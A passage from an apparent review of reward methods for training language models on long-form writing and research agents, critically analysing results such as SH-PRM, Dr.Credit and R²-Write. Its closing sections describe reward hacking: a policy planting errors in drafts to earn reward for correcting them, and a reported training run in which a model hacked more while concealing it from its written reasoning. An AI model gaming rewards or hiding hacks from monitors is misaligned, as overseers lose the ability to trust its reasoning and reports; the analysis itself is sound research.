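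The balance between penalty and reward matters more than how finely credit is assigned. On the financial questions, when Li and colleagues removed the positive advantages from the 8B model's training, the share of answers as full as the untrained model's fell from 57.9 to 36.1 per cent, and accuracy also fell, to 78.2 per cent. With a fixed +1 for every supported token, 77.4 per cent of answers were as full as the untrained model's, but only 49.6 per cent were accurate. FSPO, an earlier method that also adjusts credit within the answer, reached 59.4 per cent accuracy on these questions, far below the accuracy achieved with the whole-answer reward.

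The same verifier supplied the training signal and measured accuracy, so these gains may be somewhat inflated. A separate judge preferred BALTO's answers to those of the whole-answer policy in most settings, but on the financial questions with the 4B model it preferred the whole-answer policy's answers 57.7 per cent of the time.

### True claims that nobody asked for

Trainers can also discourage short answers without scoring sentences separately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check every claim in an answer against web searches but combine the results into one reward:

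reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. The first term alone led to short answers, because it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty. Adding the second term encourages digression. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent this. With all three terms, the share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six test sets, and the answers contained 23 per cent more supported claims.

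Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tried to reproduce such gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they retrained one 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods. One of these, FactAlign, labels single sentences as well as whole answers. After training with FactAlign, 34.3 per cent of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 35.1 per cent before, and the number of claims barely changed. The rerun of the method from Chen and colleagues did not produce a large gain either, but it used a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

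Amatya and colleagues also found that 36 per cent of the biographies from that rerun contained true claims that did not address the prompt. This was at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers, so the training probably did not create the problem, but counting supported claims did not remove it. A sentence reward for accuracy also fails to penalise irrelevant claims unless something else scores relevance, as in Fine-Grained RLHF.

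The longest answers in this group of experiments come from *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on questions that call for dozens of facts. Their scorers are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, the policy has to keep, correct or retract it, and other probes reward good corrections and retractions. The complete system, which also monitors and repairs answers as the policy writes them, reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Without this monitoring and repair, the trained policy made 10 per cent fewer false claims than the original model.

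The policy's answers averaged 63.4 claims and the original model's 63.6, so that smaller gain did not come from making fewer claims. However, training rewarded repairs to individual claims and did not score how the policy selected or arranged its facts.

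## Paragraph-level rewards for reports and rewards for research agents

Most answers in the sentence-level experiments were short collections of facts, so how the parts fitted together mattered little, but it matters a great deal in a report. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues tested step rewards on reports of about 6,400 tokens with SH-PRM, a "short-horizon process reward method". SH-PRM trains the model on each part of a report using only that part's score, so it can favour an opening that leads to a worse report. It relies on a coherence score to make the parts fit together.

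### Eight versions of one section

The training data consist of 1,378 reports on 80 subjects. Each report has a research question and an outline of three to six section titles, both written by a language model. SH-PRM turns every section into a separate exercise, for a total of 6,163.

1. The policy receives the question, the whole outline, the title of the section it has to write, and a reference text for all the earlier sections.
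2. It writes eight versions of the section.
3. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each version from 0 to 5 on adherence (does it keep to the section title?), coherence (does it follow smoothly from the text before it?) and relevance (does it answer the research question?).
4. The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO's formula turns it into an advantage by comparing the eight versions.

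Xu and colleagues call the unit a paragraph, but it averages about 1,480 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, so it is closer to a section.

Suppose the outline for the street-light report has four sections, and the policy has to write the second, on what LEDs would save. With invented scores, one group might look like this:

| Version | Adherence | Coherence | Relevance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
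| A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | +0.71 |
| C | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.0 | +0.71 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| E | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | −0.71 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | −2.12 |

The mean reward is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Version G loses marks for coherence because it repeats figures from the first section, and version H digresses into the history of street lighting. All eight versions continue the same text, so their scores are more directly comparable than scores for the second sections of eight different reports would be.

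None of the three criteria covers factual accuracy, so version A could still rank first even if it falsely claimed that LEDs use a tenth of the power of the old lamps.

The reference text also makes training easier than the real task, because the policy always continues a sound earlier section that it did not write. It gets no practice building on its own weak opening or staying consistent with a figure it gave three pages earlier.

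### How much of the gain came from the rubric

The main test was DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. The judge scores each report for completeness, insight, instruction following and readability, and combines these into an overall score out of 100. Every model received the same outline and source documents for each question, so the test measures how well a model writes a report from them, but not how well it plans or does research.

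| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| None, best of 8 samples | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three rubric scores per section (SH-PRM) | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM beat the whole-report reward on all three models, but it used both a finer-grained reward and a more detailed rubric for the judge. The table row with one overall score per section separates the effects of these two changes.

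| Model | Gain from scoring sections | Further gain from the rubric | Rubric's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13 | 1.06 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 2.36 | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.95 | 1.61 | 45% |

About half of the gain on the smaller models, and most of it on the largest, came with the rubric. A judge can also apply a rubric to a whole report, as in Writer-R1, so this part of the gain is weak evidence for step rewards. The rest doesn't measure the effect of finer credit alone, because the judge used a different prompt for the whole-report reward, which asked for a single score covering usability, relevance and fluency.

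In the best-of-8 row, the untrained model writes eight reports and the rubric-based scorer picks one. For Qwen3-8B, this did better than training on whole-report scores or on one overall score per section, and SH-PRM improved on it by only 0.81. Best-of-8 added more than five points on Qwen3-8B but less than one on each of the other two models, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. It also requires the model to write eight reports every time one is needed, whereas training is done once.

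They also retrained Qwen3-32B leaving out one criterion at a time. The overall score fell from 38.84 to 35.03 without relevance, 36.04 without coherence and 36.36 without adherence. Removing coherence lowered the readability score by 2.53 points, which fits the idea that this criterion helps connect the sections. But all three versions did worse than the version trained with a single overall score per section, and the one without relevance did worse than the model with no training. It is hard to see why two sensible criteria should work worse than one vague one. Xu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, and differences of a point or two may partly reflect chance.

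### What people and a second judge made of the reports

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both the training and the test scores, so the policy may have learned to write text that this particular judge scores highly. Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this.

In the first, three annotators ranked three reports on each of the 100 questions without knowing which model had written which. The published mean ranks, where lower is better, are 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.41 for whole-report training and 2.72 for the untrained model. These figures cannot all be right, because each ranking consists of a 1, a 2 and a 3, so the means must add up to 6, but they add up to 6.97.

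The published win rates do fit together. SH-PRM beat whole-report training in 56 per cent of comparisons and the untrained model in 60 per cent, and whole-report training beat the untrained model in 56 per cent. A model's mean rank is 1 plus its chance of losing to each rival, which gives

SH-PRM: 1 + 0.44 + 0.40 = 1.84

whole-report training: 1 + 0.56 + 0.44 = 2.00

untrained: 1 + 0.60 + 0.56 = 2.16

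The rank of 1.84 is therefore still correct, but the other two models' ranks were probably much closer to it than published. A 56 per cent win rate is 168 wins and 132 losses. If the 300 rankings were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. But all three annotators ranked the same reports, so the rankings were not independent, and the evidence that people prefer SH-PRM is weaker than the 4 per cent figure implies.

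In the second check, another judge, Qwen-A30B, scored the reports from the Qwen3-8B models.

| Score and judge | Untrained | Whole-report reward | SH-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Gemini | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Overall, Qwen | 33.95 | 35.01 | 36.20 |
| Insight, Gemini | 22.73 | 26.41 | 29.56 |
| Insight, Qwen | 31.47 | 31.25 | 31.46 |

The order of the three models is the same, but SH-PRM's lead over whole-report training shrinks from 2.19 to 1.19, and its lead over the untrained model from 6.12 to 2.25. Insight, which improved more than anything except readability in Gemini's scores, did not improve at all in Qwen's. Qwen's overall score rose by more than two points over the untrained model, which is odd because none of the four component scores it combines rose by as much as one. Xu and colleagues describe the check as limited.

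Much of the measured gain therefore seems specific to the judge that supplied the rewards. Some of it probably holds for other judges, since the human rankings also show a gain.

### Adding up the section scores at the end

One control in the SH-PRM experiments comes closer to isolating credit assignment. The judge scored each section as before, but training added up the section scores and gave every section the advantage of the total. On Qwen3-8B the results were:

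| Reward | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 63.7 |
| Section scores, added up | 34.16 | 68.8 |
| Section scores, kept separate (SH-PRM) | 35.61 | 70.6 |

Keeping the scores separate instead of merging them into one number added 1.45 points on DeepResearch Bench and 1.8 on WritingBench. On WritingBench, judging the sections produced most of the improvement over the whole-report reward, even when training merged the scores.

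Xu and colleagues gave the control a larger group of samples to compensate for the noise in a total score, and argue that its lower performance is therefore not due to noise. The size of this group is unclear. They write that they increased it to match the number of sections in a report, but reports had three to six sections and the normal group size was already eight. If section scores are independent, a four-section report needs about four times as many samples. If the control had fewer, noise could still explain the gap.

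Better-controlled evidence comes from models that describe images. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) placed three, five or seven unrelated photographs side by side and trained a model to describe each one. Each description was rewarded for its similarity in meaning to a human-written reference. One version of the training averaged these rewards into a single advantage for the whole output, and the other gave each description its own advantage. The two versions were otherwise the same, and the results are averages of three runs.

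| Photographs | Gain from separate advantages, 2B model | Gain from separate advantages, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

The similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.38, so the gains are between 3 and 9 per cent. They are largest for seven photographs, as expected from the first premise.

Descriptions of unrelated photographs do not need to fit together. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained models to write captions for scientific figures with two to seven panels, where the panels share a subject. Here they tried a mixture:

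advantage = ½ × advantage of the panel's caption + ½ × advantage of the whole caption

On the 4-billion-parameter model, training on separate captions scored higher than training on the whole for individual captions (0.404 against 0.392), but slightly lower for the whole (0.412 against 0.416). Training on a mixture of the two also scored 0.404 for individual captions and had the highest score for the whole, 0.420. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the mixture won more often than it lost against both alternatives, by 8.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the model and the alternative.

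This is the clearest evidence on the second premise, that raising the scores of the parts improves the whole. The premise held only partly when the parts depended on one another, and adding a score for the whole made up the loss. SH-PRM has no score for the whole. Whether the result applies to reports is uncertain, because every caption had a reference to compare it with and a section of an open-ended report does not. Giving each part separate credit also had mixed results when the outputs were very short. On questions about charts, it changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.9 points when the model answered directly, but raised it by 1.0 to 3.2 points when the model reasoned before each answer.

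### How many sections

Xu and colleagues varied the number of sections per report on Qwen3-8B.

| Sections | DeepResearch Bench, overall | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 64.3 |

Their explanation is that the reward is too coarse with two sections, while eight or ten break up the report. This is plausible, since a section has to be long enough for a judge to assess an argument.

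The exact numbers are hard to trust. The 36.95 for six sections is higher than the 35.61 that SH-PRM scored with the same model in the main results, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains why. The set-up was probably different, because the WritingBench score was lower than in the main results, at 67.4 instead of 70.6. The columns of the published results also appear to be misaligned. The figures under "insight" are all 42 or 43, whereas in the main results the model scored 29.56 for insight and 42.55 for instruction following. If the columns are misaligned, 36.95 is a score for completeness. Six sections score best in either case, but one unexplained experiment is weak evidence for choosing a step size.

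### Stability and cost

Training on whole-report scores was unstable in these experiments and collapsed at around step 80 without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the model's quality score on held-out prompts levelled off at about 3.3, while training with SH-PRM raised it to about 4.3. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between sections.

Whole-text rewards do not always lead to collapse. LongWriter-Zero improved greatly with them, even without a KL penalty. It combined three scores, whereas the baseline for SH-PRM used a single score from a judge. That baseline may have collapsed as much because of its score as because of the length of the text.

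SH-PRM took 52.8 seconds per training step, compared with 45.2 for whole-report training. It reached the target performance in 300 steps, or 4.4 hours, while whole-report training was still unstable after 450 steps and 5.6 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that SH-PRM used 1.16 times as many tokens in total. But their formula counts only the prompt for whole-report training and omits the roughly 6,400-token report that the policy writes. If the report were included, whole-report training would use more tokens than SH-PRM.

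The resources SH-PRM requires are therefore manageable, at least for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the only sizes that Xu and colleagues tried. Larger models may gain less from it, because the judge has fewer faults to find in sections that are already good. The 32-billion-parameter model gained least from section scores alone, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Better scores for the whole report

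Whether step rewards are worth having also depends on how good a whole-report reward can be. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared several. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write a report, with eight reports per question and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Every method gave all the tokens in a report the same advantage, and the methods differed only in how they turned the judge's opinions into a reward. After two passes through the training data, the scores on DeepResearch Bench were:

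| Reward for the whole report | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 |
| One overall score | 32.14 |
| Rubric scores, combined | 41.20 |
| Rubric scores, each normalised separately | 50.71 |
| Share of wins in comparisons of every pair | 50.57 |
| Points won in the best tournament | 55.09 |

In that tournament, the judge compares four reports at a time and picks two to advance. Each win earns a point. The process repeats eight times with the reports reshuffled, and the points, rescaled from 0 to 1, become the reward.

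The scores are not comparable with those for SH-PRM, because the judge and the task differ. But changing the whole-report reward within a single set-up changed the result by 23 points, while SH-PRM improved on its own baseline by between 2 and 4 points. That baseline resembles the weakest method in this comparison, which gives each report a single absolute score. Yang and colleagues argue that such scores can fail to distinguish between reports on the same question, which gives GRPO a noisy signal.

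The team used the same judge for training and testing, so some of the 23 points may come from fitting that judge's preferences rather than from writing better reports. They also ran each configuration only once, and the ten tournament designs scored anywhere from 46.04 to 55.09, so the best score is partly luck. Still, even the worst design beat the combined rubric scores by almost five points. Xu and colleagues did not test SH-PRM against a reward of this kind, so a better comparison of whole reports might work as well as scoring their sections.

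### Scoring searches in place of paragraphs

A research agent searches and reads before it writes, and each search is a natural step to reward. An early test of step rewards for such agents used questions with short answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia two or three times. The final answer earned 1 if it matched the known answer exactly and 0 otherwise. A search has no known correct answer to match, so a scorer judged each one by general principles, which give the method its name, Principle Process Reward (PPR).

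The scorer is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 2,000 search records. It reads the question, the earlier searches and the current step, and picks the principles that apply. These cover, for example, whether the policy drew the right information from the last results, whether the new query is a good one, and whether another search was necessary. The scorer then writes a short analysis and a score such as 4 out of 6, which becomes a step score of 0.67.

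This scorer was not very accurate. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of good and bad steps, it classified 61.3 per cent correctly, compared with 59.0 per cent for the same model before fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored 11.6 per cent because it often answered the question instead of grading the step.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

When the team simply used both rewards as they were, training became unstable. Their remedy, ReNorm, centres the two rewards and adds them for every step:

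reward for a step = (step score − average step score) + (answer score − average answer score)

In practice they assume that both averages are one half, which reduces the formula to

reward for a step = step score + answer score − 1

| Step score | Reward if the final answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

No step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, however highly the scorer rates it. The policy therefore can't gain from searches that look good but don't lead to success, though a good search in a failed attempt is still penalized less than a bad one.

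The team compared ReNorm with other ways of combining the rewards on the 3-billion-parameter model. These are average accuracies on three sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReNorm | 49.1% |
| Step scores added to the final reward | 44.6% |
| Step scores rescaled to sum to between 0 and 1 | 43.6% |
| Step and answer rewards without normalisation | 38.4% |
| ReNorm, but a scorer without principles | 35.5% |

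Search-R1, an agent trained only on whether its answers were right, averaged 42.9 per cent on the same questions. So step scores improved results when ReNorm tied them to the answer, but worsened results when the team used them without adjustment.

PPR averaged 37.5 per cent over seven sets of questions with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.7 per cent for the best agent trained on answers alone. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.0 and 38.1 per cent. When Xu, Li and colleagues replaced their scorer with general models, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored only 32.6 to 34.9 per cent, below the agents trained without step rewards.

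The fine-tuned scorer was barely more accurate than the untuned one, so accuracy alone can hardly explain that difference. A more likely reason is that the fine-tuned model almost always produced a score in the required format, while the untuned ones did so only 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the policy received a low reward whenever a score was missing. In training on one question set, PPR's reward rose steadily, while Search-R1 and the runs with the general scorers either collapsed before step 300 or fluctuated severely.

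ReNorm relies on an exact check of the answer, which a report doesn't have. A judge's score could replace that check, but the simple formula would then depend on how high the judge tends to score. If the judge gave most reports 0.8, any step scoring above 0.2 in those reports would earn a positive reward, even if the report was poor compared with the others. The full formula would correct for this by subtracting the measured averages. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that PPR also lacks results on searches with dozens of steps, where credit for single steps should matter most.

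### Paying for new evidence

Two systems from 2026 apply step rewards to agents that write full reports. The first, *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge to score the finished report against a rubric for each question. The same judge also reads every web page the agent opens and decides what it adds towards each rubric item, given a record of what earlier pages established.

Suppose one item for the street-light report is the power that LEDs save. The first page the agent opens has a manufacturer's estimate, which earns 0.2 as partial support. The second page repeats the estimate and earns nothing. The third has measurements from a neighbouring town and earns 0.5. The search that found the third page also receives the 0.5, so the agent learns to write queries that find such pages. A search can earn a further 0.1 for each item that its result snippets support directly,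 if the agent never opens the pages. No step can earn more than 1 in total.

The advantage of each research step is the sum of two parts, one from the step's own credit and one from the final report's score. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, data, report score and number of training steps.

| Test | Report score only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|
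| DeepResearch Bench | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchQA | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| ResearchRubrics | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Held-out training questions | 67.4 | 70.6 |

Step credit for relevant pages helped very little unless the judge could use the record of earlier evidence to tell whether a page was new. On three of the tests, removing the credit altogether lowered scores by an average of 3.5 points, and keeping it but judging each page in isolation lowered them by 3.0. Removing the report score from the research steps lowered them by 2.3 points, so neither signal could replace the other.

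Training with step credit also took 11 hours (15 per cent) less over 200 steps, even with the extra judging. The agent learned to find what it needed in fewer steps. When limited to eight research steps in tests, it scored 67.7, higher than the baseline scored at any limit.

This is stronger evidence for step rewards than the SH-PRM results, because the baseline differs in only one respect and the gains appear on all four tests. But Zhu and colleagues give step credit only for the research, and train the text of the report on a single score, as in the baseline. Their results therefore support step rewards for gathering evidence, where a judge can check a page against a list, but don't show whether scoring paragraphs improves prose.

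Step credit also helps when every attempt in a group gets the same final score, because differences between the steps are then the only signal left. *ARBOR* (2026), another method for search agents, addresses this case.

### Credit for the plan

The other system does score the writing as one of its steps. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide the work of an 8-billion-parameter agent into four stages: plan, research, review and answer. The judge compares several attempts at the same question, draws up criteria for each stage and scores every attempt on them. Unlike SH-PRM, the method credits a stage with later scores as well as its own:

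return for stage k = score of stage k + Σ over later stages j of [ weight(k, j) × score of stage j ]

Suppose a plan scores 0.6 and the later stages score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. If each later score has a weight of 0.5, the plan's return is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.55. A dull plan that leads to a good report can earn a higher return than an impressive plan that doesn't, whereas training on immediate scores would favor the impressive plan.

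Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report that training with stage scores gave better average performance than GRPO that scored only the answer. Their full system averaged 55.5 on four tests of long-form research, the highest among the open models they compared. The system also learns from written reflections on earlier attempts, so the 55.5 does not isolate the effect of stage scores.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, got worse results when they passed credit back. Letting research steps share in the credit of later ones, with a small discount for distance, lowered the average over the four tests from 61.7 to 59.9. The two results are compatible because in Dr.Credit every research step already receives the score of the final report. The extra credit therefore gave the policy little new information and blurred the distinction between useful and useless steps.

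### A judge with nothing to check against

Not every attempt has worked. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes training a model to reason over long documents, though its answers may be short. When a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also rewarded the model for reasoning coherently and drawing correctly on what it had found, the average score fell from 57.58 to 56.29.

They suggest two reasons. The reward for the answer was already informative, so a second reward could add little. The judge also had no record of which passages contained the evidence, so it had to score the reasoning by how plausible it sounded. Dr.Credit's judge has the text of the page, a list of what the report needs and a record of what the agent has already found. SH-PRM's judge has the outline and the earlier sections, which are enough to detect a digression or a repetition but not a false figure.

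## Rewarding the reasoning written before the text

The extra judge that lowered results in *Beyond Reward Engineering* was scoring the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and training can reward steps in that reasoning as well as steps in the finished text. SH-PRM rewards sections that the council will read, so improving a section directly improves the report. The council never reads the reasoning, so rewarding it improves the report only if the reasoning shapes the text. For example, noticing that a payback figure looks wrong is useful only if the model then corrects the figure.

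A model's text can depend only weakly on the reasoning written before it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that written reasoning may not match how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning. If a model relies little on its written reasoning, rewarding that reasoning can do little to improve the text.

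### How much reasoning helps writing

In April 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, measured how much existing models gain from reasoning first. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without it:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (long answers of several kinds) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH 500 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
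| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 20.9 | 67.3 |

Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern. The contrast may be slightly exaggerated, because the mathematics scores are based on correct answers, while the writing scores are a judge's ratings, which may differ little between competent texts.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify what the models did in their reasoning. The models often checked a result or abandoned a failed approach on mathematics, but on writing tasks they mostly planned and hardly ever looked for mistakes. Yet a draft can contain many faults that rereading would catch, such as a missed instruction, a repeated point or a wrong citation. LongWriter-Zero's large gain from planning also suggests that reasoning can improve writing more once a model has been trained to use it.

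### Teaching a model to reflect

R²-Write, short for reflection and revision, first teaches the policy by example. To make each example, a writer model drafts a text and a judge criticises it against a rubric. The writer rewrites the criticism as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I notice that", and then revises the draft. The process repeats for at most three rounds and keeps a revision only if the judge's score rises. The first draft and the reflections form the example's reasoning, and the final version is its answer. The policy is trained to imitate 3,000 of these examples before reinforcement learning on 5,000 other requests.

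One case in the paper is a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary. The plan schedules a celebrity event from 14:00 to 16:00 in the same plaza as a light show from 12:00 to 20:00. A reflection identifies the overlap, and the revision moves the show to the evening. Readers can confirm this clash from the plan itself. Another reflection raises the celebrities' fees, based on the claim that they are 30 to 40 per cent below market rates. The printed case gives no source for those rates, but the mark for budgeting rises from 5 to 9.

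### The reward formula

During reinforcement learning, a language model extracts the reflections from the policy's reasoning, meaning the passages where it notices a problem and proposes a fix. A judge then asks three questions about each one. Is the problem real and worth fixing? Does the fix agree with the rubric? Does the finished text carry it out? Reflection i scores

r_i = +1 if all three answers are yes, and −1 otherwise

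and the step reward is the average over the K reflections:

R_p = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

The finished text has its own reward, R_a. The judge compares the text with a reference for the same request and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For stories and other creative pieces, the references came with the data. For reports, the team collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and used whichever scored highest on the rubric.

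The total reward is

R = α × R_a + (1 − α) × R_p if R_a > 0

R = 0 if R_a = 0

With α at 0.25, the reflections carry three quarters of the weight whenever the text wins or ties.

| Finished text | All reflections pass | Half pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Tie | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These weights have odd effects. A winning text with nine good reflections out of ten earns 0.85, less than a tying text with ten out of ten. If fewer than a third of the reflections are good, a win earns less than a loss.

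R²-Write also assigns credit less precisely than the term "process reward" implies. It scores each reflection separately but then combines the scores into one number for the whole output, much as the SH-PRM control added up its section scores. A useful reflection and a pointless one in the same output therefore receive the same reward. R²-Write trains with PPO, whose predictor of future reward may partly distinguish the two.

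### Results with and without the step reward

The team reports results for Qwen3-8B after each stage of training. DeepResearch Gym tests writing reports from supplied web pages, and DiscoX tests translating long specialist texts between Chinese and English.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation only | Plus reward for the text | Plus step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.84 | 80.71 | 82.22 | 83.80 |
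| DeepResearch Gym, key points covered | 63.78 | 70.05 | 71.63 | 72.50 |
| DeepResearch Gym, key points contradicted (lower is better) | 2.62 | 2.33 | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| DeepResearch Gym, quality | 5.98 | 7.19 | 7.46 | 7.80 |
| DiscoX, accuracy | 18.80 | 22.70 | 23.16 | 23.50 |
| DiscoX, fluency | 8.74 | 10.06 | 10.91 | 10.82 |

Imitation produced about three quarters of the total gain on WritingBench. The step reward added 1.58 points, roughly as much as the text reward had added before it. It helped on both writing tests but made little difference to translation, where fluency fell slightly.

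These gains are less likely than SH-PRM's to come from optimizing for one particular judge, because different models supplied the training rewards and the test scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the rewards, while WritingBench has its own trained scorer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the other tests. But the differences are small, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

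The way the judge scored the finished text mattered more than the step reward. In a separate experiment without the imitation stage, Qwen3-8B scored 78.42 on WritingBench when trained on comparisons with a reference, and 73.42 when trained on the judge's marks for single texts. Tournament-GRPO's results also suggest that comparisons work better.

The step reward changed the reasoning. The team scored reflections on WritingBench with the same three questions as in training. Reflections scored 0.586 after imitation, 0.660 after training on the text reward alone and 0.805 with the step reward. If the score is an average of +1s and −1s, as in training, the share of reflections that passed rose from 79 to 83 and then 90 per cent. The reasoning was also 20 per cent shorter than with the text reward alone. The reward formula encourages this, since dropping a doubtful reflection raises the average.

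It is less certain whether better reflections caused the better texts. When the team trained the model to imitate only the final texts, it scored 76.70 on WritingBench instead of 80.71. This suggests that examples of reflection are useful for training, but it doesn't show that each reflection changes the text that follows it. A more direct test would be to remove a reflection halfway through the reasoning, let the model finish, and check whether the fault the reflection identified remains in the text.

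### What the condition blocks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues give the step reward only when R_a is above zero, to limit reward hacking. This condition stops the policy from earning reward for impressive reflections followed by a poor text. The third question, whether the text carries out the fix, prevents it from being rewarded for promising improvements it never makes. ReNorm ties step scores to outcomes in a different way.

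Averaging removes the simplest reason to pad the reasoning, because ten good reflections score no higher than one. But padding still raises the reward when a reflection has failed. With one good reflection and one bad one, R_p is 0. Adding eight good reflections that each correct a trivial fault raises R_p to 0.8 and the reward for a winning text from 0.25 to 0.85.

The condition also doesn't exclude text that beats the reference for reasons other than quality. If the judge gives flattery higher scores, a flattering report beats the reference and earns the step reward as well.

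### Staged corrections

A policy can also earn rewards by introducing errors and then fixing them. Suppose it could have correctly stated from the start that the street lights will pay for themselves in six years. Instead, it writes "eight years" in its draft, notes in its reflection that £252,000 divided by £42,000 is six, and puts six in the finished report. The reflection earns +1 because it identifies a real problem and gives the right fix, which the finished report carries out. The report is no better than it would have been without the error and its correction. Requiring the report to win its comparison doesn't prevent this, because a good report wins anyway.

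The policy may not even need to plant the mistake in its draft. In the published prompts, the judge that scores the reflections receives the request, the rubric, the finished text and the extracted passages, but not the rest of the reasoning, so it cannot check whether the draft ever contained the mistake.

The prompt for extracting reflections adds to the pressure because it covers every check the policy makes, including checks against the request. If the policy checks the word count and finds it correct, the judge may score that check −1 because it uncovered no real problem, so the policy can lose reward for an honest check.

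If the policy is rewarded for fixing an error but not penalized for making one, it can gain reward by introducing errors and then correcting them. A simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles for a similar reason: it was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalized for moving away. Potential-based shaping would make the penalty for introducing an error equal to the reward for removing it, so a deliberate error and its correction would add no net reward. The trainer would then have to score the draft too.

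Scoring drafts would also show whether staging occurs. If the drafts get worse during training while the finished texts stay the same, the policy is probably planting mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Other judges found that the finished texts improved, so staging is unlikely to explain everything the policy learned, but it could explain part of the rise in the reflection score.

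### Google's accidental penalty

A more general objection is that scoring written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an example that Google came across by accident, in a training run where a penalty meant for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

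| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model hacked more but wrote much less about it, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention fell only from 89 to 80.

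In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without such a penalty.

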